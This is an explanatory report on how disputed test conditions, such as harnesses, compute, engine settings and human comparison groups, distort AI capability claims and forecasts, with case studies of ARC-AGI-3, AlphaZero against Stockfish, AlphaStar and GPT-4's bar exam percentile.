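# How disputed test conditions in landmark AI results distort capability forecasts

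## Background: what a capability claim contains and how forecasts use it

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The same day, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed because of the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and its interface to the test.

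Many capability forecasts, which are dated predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, start from a headline claim, the single number or comparison that an announcement leads with and the press repeats. The headline claim often leaves out the test conditions, which are everything besides the system that affects the score, such as hardware, time, settings and the number of attempts. Outsiders may then dispute the conditions and run a re-test. If the number changes, every forecast that relied on the old one needs to be rechecked.

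A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so different systems can take the same test. Elicitation is the effort evaluators spend, through prompts, tools, computing power and repeated attempts, to get a system's best performance. It can change scores a great deal. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A human baseline is the group of people evaluators compare a system with, and the conditions those people worked under.

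### The five parts of a claim

To check a score, a reader needs to know the version of the system, the test items, the conditions, the scoring rule and the comparison group. Changing any of these can change the score even when the underlying technology is the same. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, illustrates several of them.

The version tested matters because it may differ from the one the company sells. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. The version customers received at launch refuses to write such attacks. The score is therefore the right starting point for estimating what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model, but not what a subscriber could do with it at launch.

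OpenAI also built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026, because the old, published flaws may have been in the models' training data (a problem called contamination). Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old items and about seven times Sol's on the new ones.

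Computing power is the easiest test condition to see. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first ARC test within a compute limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation, according to the test's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The harness can have an effect of similar size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in another harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standardised harness.

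It is unclear how general this is. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared changing the harness with rerunning the same harness on the same tasks. On a set of hard tasks, each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Some models did show real harness effects, but the direction varied by model, so a correction measured on one model does not carry over to the next. Whether the harness counts as a test condition depends on what one wants to judge. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several harnesses if the model is the object of interest, and treating the harness as part of the system if people will deploy the two together.

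The scoring rule turns raw outcomes into a percentage. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported 88.0% for Astra with one try at each task and 99.2% with up to four. The higher figure is a best-of-k score, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Under the rule in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player who completes a level earns roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the player's own number. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1%, while a rule without the square would give it 10%. A model can therefore finish most of the games and still score low because it takes many more actions than people do.

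The comparison group decides what "human level" means. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid 458 members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco and gave each person one attempt at each game. It first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline and later switched to the median player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this switch and a slightly higher cap on the score per level together added about half a point to scores. That is about as much as the best model's entire score at the test's release, which was 0.50%.

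The median also covers only the people who completed the level. In one of the public games, 2 of the 14 people who tried it finished, so the "median human" on its later levels is the median of the small minority who succeeded. The human figure of 100% for the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, can mislead in a similar way. It means only that at least two people solved each task. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, its writer knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the semi-private tasks, which are used to rank AI systems.

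With all five parts included, the claim behind the smaller of Astra's two numbers is too long for a headline. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort in ARC Prize's standard harness, scored 62.7% on 55 semi-private games, measured by squared action efficiency against the median successful human player.

### How forecasts use claims

Forecasters most often use capability claims to extend a trend line. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes extending this trend to the end of 2026. The best model measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under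 20 hours. The forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend, but later concluded that this was still too low.

Some forecasts use a capability trend as one input to a larger model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's model has used METR's time horizons to set how much computing progress that milestone requires. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The reasons included both a new version of METR's test and scores for newer models, as well as a cut in the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

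Claims also settle forecasting questions, under written rules called resolution criteria. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked when an AI would reach 85% on the first ARC test. It resolved to 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement, while the Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* shows a community prediction of July 2026, from only four forecasters. A similar question on the prediction market Manifold limited running costs, and one trader argued that o3 should not count because it passed 85% only by spending far more than the limit.

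A dispute over test conditions matters to such a question only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of its threshold. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relies on the official leaderboard, and both of Astra's scores are above 50%. If the question had asked about 70%, the answer would have depended on which harness was used.

Capability claims also influence forecasts less formally, through expert judgement. After o3, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that after Astra, Chollet called progress twice as fast as expected and brought forward his forecast of artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn any skill a human can. Experts seldom record how much each result contributed to an update, so when a re-test changes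 a result, it is hard to say how much of the update they should reverse.

Finally, a claim can trigger a policy threshold. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards at Astra's launch partly because it judged that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. An error of a few points distorts a trend line only modestly, but near a threshold it can determine whether a company has to act. Some forecasts also concern thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey that asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its risk level in four areas. The question about one of them, persuasion, was left unresolved after OpenAI removed that area from its framework.

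### Three errors

A disputed condition can make the level wrong, the slope wrong or the meaning wrong. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented.

Suppose a model scores 62% under generous conditions and 52% under the conditions a forecaster cares about, and that scores rise by two points a month. A forecaster who starts from 62% overestimates the current score by ten points and will expect every later milestone five months too early, even with the correct rate of progress.

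The slope goes wrong when the conditions change between two measurements. Write the reported score at time t as T(t) + B(t), where T is the score under the conditions of interest and B is the bias. The slope between two dates t₁ and t₂ is then

(T(t₂) − T(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁) + (B(t₂) − B(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁).

If the bias is the same on both dates, the B term is zero and the slope is correct. Otherwise, the forecaster mistakes a growing bias for progress or a shrinking one for a slowdown. In the table, the unbiased score rises from 40% in January to 52% in July, and the forecaster extends a straight line to 90%.

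| Bias in the reported scores | January | July | Points per month | Months from July to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 52 | 2.0 | 19 |
| +10 points both times | 50 | 62 | 2.0 | 14 |
| +10 points in July only | 40 | 62 | 3.7 | 8 |
| +10 points in January only | 50 | 52 | 0.3 | 114 |

The same ten-point inflation in scores shifts the forecast by five months if it is constant and by eleven if it begins halfway through the period. If it disappears halfway, for instance after a stricter re-test, progress seems almost to stop.

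When Astra launched, a widely shared comparison set its score of 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from a different one, and that its own outlet had printed the comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain over Sol, but one of 55 points rather than 92.

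Time horizons grow by doubling, so a biased test measures their growth rate correctly only if it overstates or understates every horizon by the same factor. Suppose the true horizon goes from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, which is two doublings. A test that always overstates by half shows 1.5 and 6 hours, which is also two doublings. A test that always adds two hours shows 3 and 6 hours, which is only one doubling, so the apparent pace is half the true one.

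Even when a test is flawless, forecasters can misjudge what its score means for real work. Suppose a model fixes 80% of the bugs in a benchmark, but only 30% of a software firm's work resembles those bugs, and the model succeeds at 20% of the rest. Its success rate across the firm's work is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%. If the next model reaches 90% on the benchmark and does no better elsewhere, the firm's figure rises only three points, to 41%. Epoch AI raises this worry about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, because the tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, unlike research on a code base of millions of lines. ARC Prize attached a similar caution to Astra's result, since the games in the test have fixed rules and closed goals. Real-world results can also exceed what forecasters expect. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey came close on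 most benchmark scores but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

### When tests understate

All of these errors can make a system look weaker than it is. A test may have too few hard tasks. Most tasks behind METR's original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, which METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) gives as a reason for building longer ones. Evaluators may also not have run the best system. The final RE-Bench score in the survey came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have beaten it.

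Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because a score of zero does not reveal its cause. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, its official policy was to test models without a harness, and every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then test them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. In another, it scored 0.0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* uses this contrast to argue for keeping such harnesses off the official leaderboard, because gains on games the builders had seen did not carry over to games they had not. The contrast also showed that in the first game the model could read the screen and play well when given the right strategy, an ability its official score did not reveal.

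## Checking hardware, time limits and settings: AlphaZero against Stockfish

Chess engines are a good place to start checking test conditions, because most of those conditions are numbers that fit in one paragraph. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI research company, announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in a 100-game match without losing a game. Chess programmers objected to the settings within days. A year later DeepMind published a re-test under conditions much closer to those of engine tournaments, and AlphaZero won again, by about half the margin.

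### The 2017 match

Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in their 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8 and drew 72. AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games with white and 3 of its 50 with black. Each program had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 parallel threads of computation, with 1 GB of memory for its table of stored positions. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

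Stockfish searches a tree of moves and replies, skips branches that cannot change its choice, and rates the positions it reaches with a formula that people built and tuned. AlphaZero uses a neural network, trained only on games it played against itself, to rate positions and decide which moves to examine. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000.

Chess players measure a margin like this in Elo points. The Elo model gives the expected score E (a win counts 1, a draw ½) of a player rated D points above the opponent:

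E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Rearranging gives (1 − E)/E = 10^(−D/400), and taking logarithms then gives the rating gap, or Elo difference, that a match score implies:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

AlphaZero scored 28 + 72/2 = 64 points from 100 games, which gives an Elo difference of D = 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or 100 points. The margin of error is wide with only 100 games. If the games were independent, the 95% range runs from about 68 to 134 Elo points. The preprint prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would turn the same score into 230 points, but the constant 400 belongs with base 10.

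The preprint also reports 1,200 more games between AlphaZero and Stockfish that the headline claim left out, 100 from each of the 12 openings most popular among human players. AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, for a score of 61.1%, or a lead of 78 Elo points. So AlphaZero was undefeated only in games from the normal starting position, and its margin was smaller when the openings varied.

### What each setting does to an engine

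The best-known objections came from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, whose comments Doggers quotes in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad first objected to the fixed time of one minute per move. In normal chess, players have a total amount of time and decide how to divide it among their moves. Stockfish's developers had worked hard on making it recognise critical positions and spend longer on them, which it couldn't do under this limit. AlphaZero had much less to lose, since even in the re-test, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*, it simply spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

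Romstad also thought the memory was far too small for the number of threads. An engine reaches the same position through many orders of moves, so it stores its results in a hash table and looks them up instead of searching again. When the table is full, new entries replace old ones. In Lejeune's forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, the Stockfish programmer Gary Linscott calculated that at 10 bytes per entry, 70 million positions a second fill 700 MB a second, so Stockfish overwrote its table about every 1.4 seconds, or some 40 times during a one-minute move.

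H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, doubted that the small hash table mattered much. Muller's rule of thumb was that an engine slows down only after it has overfilled its table about tenfold, and then loses 5 to 8 Elo points each time the memory halves. By that rule, the total loss was about 10 to 16 points.

Hobbyists then measured the effect of table size by having Stockfish play against itself. fastgm, in *AlphaZero Chess test*, gave one copy 16 GB and the other 512 MB, with 31 threads and one minute per move. The copy with more memory won 3 games, lost 1 and drew 96, a gain of 7 points, though 100 games are too few to distinguish 7 points from zero or 20. Laskos, in *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, used one thread, three seconds per move and a table much smaller than the search needed. Over 1,000 games, the undersized table made Stockfish 43 points weaker, and in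 a shorter run with seven threads the difference was 56 points. Depending on the set-up, the small table accounts for between almost none and about half of the 100-point margin.

Critics also complained that Stockfish 8 was a year old. Lejeune estimated that the development version at the time was about 40 points stronger. The preprint did not make clear whether Stockfish had an opening book (a stored list of good first moves) or endgame tables (which give perfect play once only a few pieces remain). The preprint's general description of chess engines includes both, but its list of match settings mentions neither, and critics assumed that Stockfish had played without them.

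Laskos tried to estimate the combined effect of the test conditions. To imitate AlphaZero's advantage, Laskos gave one copy of Stockfish four times as much thinking time as the other, and it won 19 games, lost 1 and drew 20. Laskos then gave the weaker copy an opening book, a normal clock and endgame tables. The stronger copy won only 3 games, lost 2 and drew 35, a lead of about 9 Elo points. Lejeune likewise expected the fixes to add about 100 Elo points to Stockfish, enough to cancel AlphaZero's lead.

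Laskos admitted that the book was tuned for play against Stockfish itself, which probably exaggerated the effect. Ras, a forum member, raised the more basic problem that Stockfish playing Stockfish shows what extra search depth is worth against a similar program. AlphaZero won many of its games by judging positions better, and extra depth might not have helped Stockfish much against that.

### Hardware without a common unit

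Which side had the hardware advantage depends on the unit of comparison. BB+, a forum poster who works in computational mathematics, estimated in *Alpha Zero* that the TPUs gave AlphaZero at least 100 times as many arithmetic operations per second, and guessed that this was worth at least 200 Elo points. Muller replied that the chips on each side probably used similar amounts of power. BB+ agreed that power was the best measure, if there was one, and put four TPUs at about 300 watts. Stockfish, however, examined almost 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero.

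Each program would have run drastically slower on the other's hardware, so giving both the same machine, as many critics wanted, would have decided the match in favour of whichever program suited that machine. A forecaster can first decide which question to answer, then check whether the match fits it. Forecasters can use the match as it stands to learn which program plays best on a 300-watt machine, but not how much of the gain came from better software with the amount of arithmetic held constant.

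Some of the confusion came from mixing up the hardware used for training with the hardware used in the match. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer, while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. DeepMind did use a supercomputer, but to train AlphaZero. During the match, AlphaZero ran on four chips and Stockfish ran on a 64-thread machine, which is considerably more powerful than a laptop.

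### The 2018 re-test

DeepMind published its full evaluation in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. This time, DeepMind copied Stockfish's settings from the final of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament that Stockfish had won.

| Condition | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
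|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | Not stated | Yes |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
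| Elo difference | 100 | 52 |

In the re-test, AlphaZero scored 155 + 839/2 = 574.5 points from 1,000 games, which the same formula converts to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255) = 52. With ten times as many games as in 2017, the 95% range narrows to roughly 44 to 60. This does not overlap with the 2017 range, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the fall.

Some published figures for these matches are wrong. ChessBase, a chess news site, reported that the re-test gave roughly the same result as before, with AlphaZero performing at +104 Elo. That lead would need a score of about 64.5%, but AlphaZero scored 57.45%, which corresponds to +52 Elo. ChessBase also gave Stockfish's hash table in the first match as 32 MB, which would exaggerate the handicap. The preprint gives 1 GB, about 30 times as much.

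We cannot tell which change caused the fall, because DeepMind changed the clock, memory, endgame tables and thread count together and also used an updated AlphaZero. Draws rose from 72% to 84% of games, as Romstad had predicted for a match under more normal conditions. Draws pull both scores towards 50%, so they shrink an Elo difference even when one side wins nearly every decisive game. AlphaZero won all 28 decisive games in 2017 and 155 of 161 in 2018.

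DeepMind also ran extra matches to address particular objections. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reported that AlphaZero did about as well against the January 2018 development version of Stockfish as against Stockfish 8. A forecaster who had subtracted 40 points for the old version would have corrected too much. The 40 points came from fast games between versions of Stockfish, and an improvement that helps against another version may not help equally against a very different opponent.

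The time handicaps are a better measure of AlphaZero's lead than the Elo difference. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, but McGourty (2018) noted in *AlphaZero really is that good* that it lost with a thirtieth. On this hardware, Stockfish therefore needed between 10 and 30 times as long to match AlphaZero. This answers the hardware objection if AlphaZero's machine was up to ten times better, but not if it was a hundred times better, as BB+ estimated.

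### Openings

The choice of openings is also a setting, and DeepMind and its critics never agreed on it. Two deterministic engines starting from the same position can play nearly the same game repeatedly, so 1,000 games may contain much less information than 1,000 independent games would. The ranges calculated above assume independent games, so they are too narrow if many games were alike.

In one match DeepMind gave Stockfish a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won a far larger share of its games with black than it had against Stockfish without the book. In a forum exchange with critics (Laskos and matthewlai, 2018, *Alphazero news*), Matthew Lai of the AlphaZero team guessed that the book removed most of Stockfish's variety, so Stockfish may often have repeated a line that was not very good. Another forum member confirmed that under default settings the book always gives the same move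 in the same position. The match is therefore weak evidence about the value of opening books in general.

The match from TCEC openings had far more variety. The programs played 100 games from each of 50 tournament openings, according to the supplement quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). DeepMind published the result only as a chart, so forum members had to estimate the numbers from it. Laskos read 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses per 100 games, an Elo difference of 31. Another reader saw a score of about 57%, an Elo difference of 49.

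Laskos regarded this as the only reliable result, because the openings were varied and neither program had chosen them. In *Alphazero news*, Lai (matthewlai, 2018) answered that many TCEC openings give one side a clear advantage. If the favoured side almost always wins, two engines of very different strength will each win with the good side and lose with the bad one, and the match will end nearly level. Both points are sound, so the relevant margin depends on whether a user cares about chess from the normal starting position or from a wide range of positions.

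DeepMind published only 10 of the 100 games from the first match. In March 2018, Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish in a Straitjacket* (2018) complained that with the other 90 missing, AlphaZero might even be much worse than Stockfish. DeepMind released 210 games with its 2018 paper, along with a description of the algorithm detailed enough for other programmers to work from. The re-test makes it hard to maintain that AlphaZero was the weaker program, but DeepMind ran the re-test itself and did not release AlphaZero's code, so outsiders still could not repeat the match.

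### What open tournaments showed

Outsiders tested the method through Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project to reproduce AlphaZero. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela, after more training and some improvements, has become far stronger than AlphaZero. Leela and Stockfish have also played each other repeatedly in public at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), with published rules, varied openings and a separate machine for each type of engine.

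Stockfish and Leela met in two finals in a row before TCEC Season 16. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who co-wrote a book about AlphaZero, recounts in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Leela went undefeated through the top division that season and beat Stockfish in their games there, yet did not qualify for the final. After Season 18, in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, he still called the contest between Stockfish and the neural-network engines a never-ending drama. In Season 19 Stockfish won the final against Leela by 54.5 to 45.5, an Elo difference of 31.

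By then Stockfish combined its old style of search with a small neural network that rated positions. A forecaster who concluded in December 2017 that learned evaluation would replace handwritten formulas was therefore right. But the 100-point margin had encouraged the mistaken conclusion that AlphaZero's whole design would leave conventional engines far behind.

### Four hours and 5,000 chips

Many news stories led with the training time. Klein wrote in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that AlphaZero needed only four hours to "learn" chess. The figure comes from the preprint, where AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of a nine-hour training run. Those ratings came from games played at one second per move, a different setting from either match.

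DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's self-play games during training. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals about 2.3 years on a single chip. The full nine hours, which produced 44 million games, equals just over five years. José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, made this calculation soon after the announcement, and The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported the result as roughly two years per TPU. Romstad called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" for the same reason.

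Training time is hard to interpret without the number of chips, since a developer can shorten a run by adding more. The reported time also changed between the two papers on AlphaZero. In Go, the preprint reported that AlphaZero overtook an earlier DeepMind program after 8 hours, while the 2018 paper reported 30. A forecaster who wants to know when others could match the result should start from the 20,000 chip-hours and ask who can afford them, because starting from the four hours would lead them to expect hobbyists to catch up almost at once.

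### Which parts of the claim survived

AlphaZero remained stronger than the Stockfish of its day under every change DeepMind tested except extreme time handicaps. Leela independently confirmed the more general claim that a program can reach that level from the rules alone. But AlphaZero's margin shrank from 100 Elo points to 52, or to between 31 and 49 with tournament openings. It also lost its unbeaten record, and its four hours of training amounted to years of computing time.

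Critics were right that the original test conditions inflated AlphaZero's lead, but mostly wrong about how much. Several expected the lead to disappear under fair conditions, but it shrank by about half. Stockfish had gained about 40 Elo points in a year, and at that rate the original margin looked like a lead of two and a half years, while the corrected margin looks like about 16 months. Few disputed results have been measured on the same scale before and after correction, so these two figures are useful for estimating how much to discount other disputed results.

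### AlphaStar's camera and clicks

DeepMind faced a similar dispute over AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time. In January 2019 the company announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. The dispute was over how the program received information about the game and how fast it could act.

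A human player sees one part of the map at a time and must move the camera to see the rest, while AlphaStar received data on all visible units across the whole map at once. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals. Critics replied that the average hid short bursts during battles, when AlphaStar made more than 1,000 precise actions a minute. Many of a professional's actions are repeated clicks with no effect, so the human averages overstated how much people were doing.

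Komincz then won a single live game against a DeepMind version that used the camera. That version had trained for only about a week, so its loss could be due to the camera, the shorter training, or both. One game would have been too few to tell even with equal training.

A paper in *Nature* reported a proper re-test in October 2019. AlphaStar now had to use a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously against the public on the game's European servers, where it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The January result had suggested that professionals could not beat AlphaStar, but under the tighter limits the best of them were no longer clearly behind it.

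## Checking the comparison group: GPT-4's bar exam percentile

Critics of the AlphaZero match could list Stockfish's settings and change them one by one. When an announcement compares a system with people, the condition to check is the human baseline, because an error there can make the claim wrong even if the system's score is correct.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took the score as given and found that it was near the 90th percentile in one group of candidates and near the 45th in another.

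### How a score becomes a percentile

A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group that scored lower. Scores on large standardised exams roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, which two numbers describe: the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean. The percentile of a score x is then

percentile = 100 × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below a point z standard deviations from the mean. Φ(0) is 0.5, so a score equal to the mean is at the 50th percentile. The test taker supplies only x. The group supplies μ and σ, so the same x earns a higher percentile in a weaker group.

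GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use and which is scored out of 400 points. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points in total, the six essays 120, and the two longer tasks, in which candidates draft legal documents from supplied materials, 80. States set their own pass marks, which range from 260 to 273, and the most common is 270.

### Where "top 10%" came from

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) ran the simulated exam in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which converts to 157 points. The average human candidate answers about 68% correctly. Two of the researchers gave GPT-4's written answers an average of 4.2 out of 6, worth another 140 points, for a total of 297. OpenAI reported 298, with 158 points for the multiple-choice half.

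The study examined whether GPT-4 would pass and barely mentioned percentiles. Martínez found one in a footnote to an early draft, which noted that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on an online chart from a recent exam. In its technical report, OpenAI cited sources for its percentiles on other exams but not for this one, and described its percentiles as conservative.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, which it writes. Illinois published percentile charts for its own very similar exam until it switched to the uniform one in July 2019, and these are probably the best-known substitute. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300, two points above GPT-4's 298, is at the 90th percentile. Martínez infers that OpenAI based its figure on a February chart, and these scores are consistent with that.

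Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many February candidates failed it the previous summer. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters there passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart and 282 on the July 2018 chart.

The claim grew stronger as it spread. The ABA Journal's headline, "Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile," was close to the original footnote. JD Supra, a legal news site, put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile on both the multiple-choice and written halves, but Martínez puts the written half at only about the 69th percentile, even among February candidates. Forbes ran a headline about GPT-4 beating 90% of "lawyers" trying to pass the bar, although most people who take the exam are not lawyers yet.

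A careful reader could have doubted the bar exam percentile without any Illinois data. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the bar exam, but only 40 points higher on the law school admission test. It made no gain on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, even though half of the bar exam is writing.

### The same score in four groups

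Martínez first replaced the February chart with the most recent July one, which puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. But the July group also includes repeat takers, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score about 16 points lower than first-time takers on the multiple-choice half. Counting them each time they take the exam makes the group look weaker than a typical class of law graduates.

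No public chart covers only first-time takers, so Martínez estimated their score distribution. First-time takers have an official mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same mean and spread, which gives a mean total of 2 × 143.8 = 287.6. Martínez then calculated the standard deviation of total scores from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, using σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean total, and z is the point on the standard normal curve below which the share of first-time takers who fail lies.

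Finally, Martínez removed everyone below 270 to approximate the people who become lawyers. The table shows where GPT-4's score falls in each group.

| Comparison group | Median total score | GPT-4 overall | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 264 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 282 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers, national estimate | 288 | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
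| First-time takers who passed | about 301 | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the last overall figure as about the 48th percentile, but the results section gives the 45th. The 45th is the better match for GPT-4's score of 298, because Martínez's conversion table puts a score of 300 at the 48th.

A reader can reproduce most of the overall column with the formula. The percentiles on the February chart imply a standard deviation of about 27 points, so GPT-4's score of 298 is (298 − 264)/27 = 1.26 standard deviations above the middle of that group. Φ(1.26) is 0.90, which is the 90th percentile. For first-time takers, Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so GPT-4's score is (298 − 287.6)/35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. Φ(0.30) is 0.62, which is the 62nd percentile.

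The passing score of 270 is 0.50 standard deviations below the first-time mean, so about 31% of first-time takers fail and 69% pass. GPT-4 outscores 62% of all first-time takers, including the 31% who failed. The other 31% passed, so GPT-4 outscores 31/69, or about 45%, of those who passed.

The assumed standard deviation of 35 affects the estimate for those who passed more than the estimate for first-time takers. If it were 30 or 40, GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers would move only to 64 or 60, because its score is close to the mean. Among those who passed, it would move to about 50 or 41. The national figures also agree with the Illinois chart. If 23% of takers were repeaters who scored 16 points lower than first-time takers on each half, the mean total would be about 280, close to the July median of 282.

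The 15th percentile for the written half is less reliable. To calculate it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that half, which assumes that nobody could pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. Martínez calls this assumption implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out.

Which row a forecaster needs depends on the question, though it is hard to think of one that calls for the February figure. Whether GPT-4 could get a licence depends on the pass mark, not a percentile. GPT-4 ranks at the 62nd percentile among new law graduates and at about the 45th among newly qualified lawyers, when compared on exam scores.

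Even the 45th percentile is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would do legal work. Candidates have no professional reason to aim far above the pass mark, so the scores of those who pass partly reflect how much they chose to study. They also sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had trained on an enormous amount of text. OpenAI checked the training data for the exam questions and found none, but the check did not cover the law those questions test.

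### The score itself

Martínez also checked GPT-4's reported score of 298 and replicated the result for the multiple-choice half. Over 50 runs, using two prompts and five settings for the randomness of the model's answers, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% originally.

The prompt affected GPT-4's score more than the randomness did. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 scored 70.9%, or about 150 points. With example questions and answers in the prompt and the best settings from the earlier runs, it scored 79.5%, or about 164 points. Among first-time takers, this raised it from the 64th to the 87th percentile. On this half of the exam, the better prompt and settings therefore moved GPT-4 by 23 percentile points, while replacing February candidates with first-time takers moves it by 16.

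The comparison group therefore made OpenAI's percentile too high, but GPT-4 may have been capable of a higher score than OpenAI reported. With 164 points on the multiple-choice half and the same essay score, its total would be 304. By the calculation above, that is about the 68th percentile among first-time takers and the 54th among those who passed.

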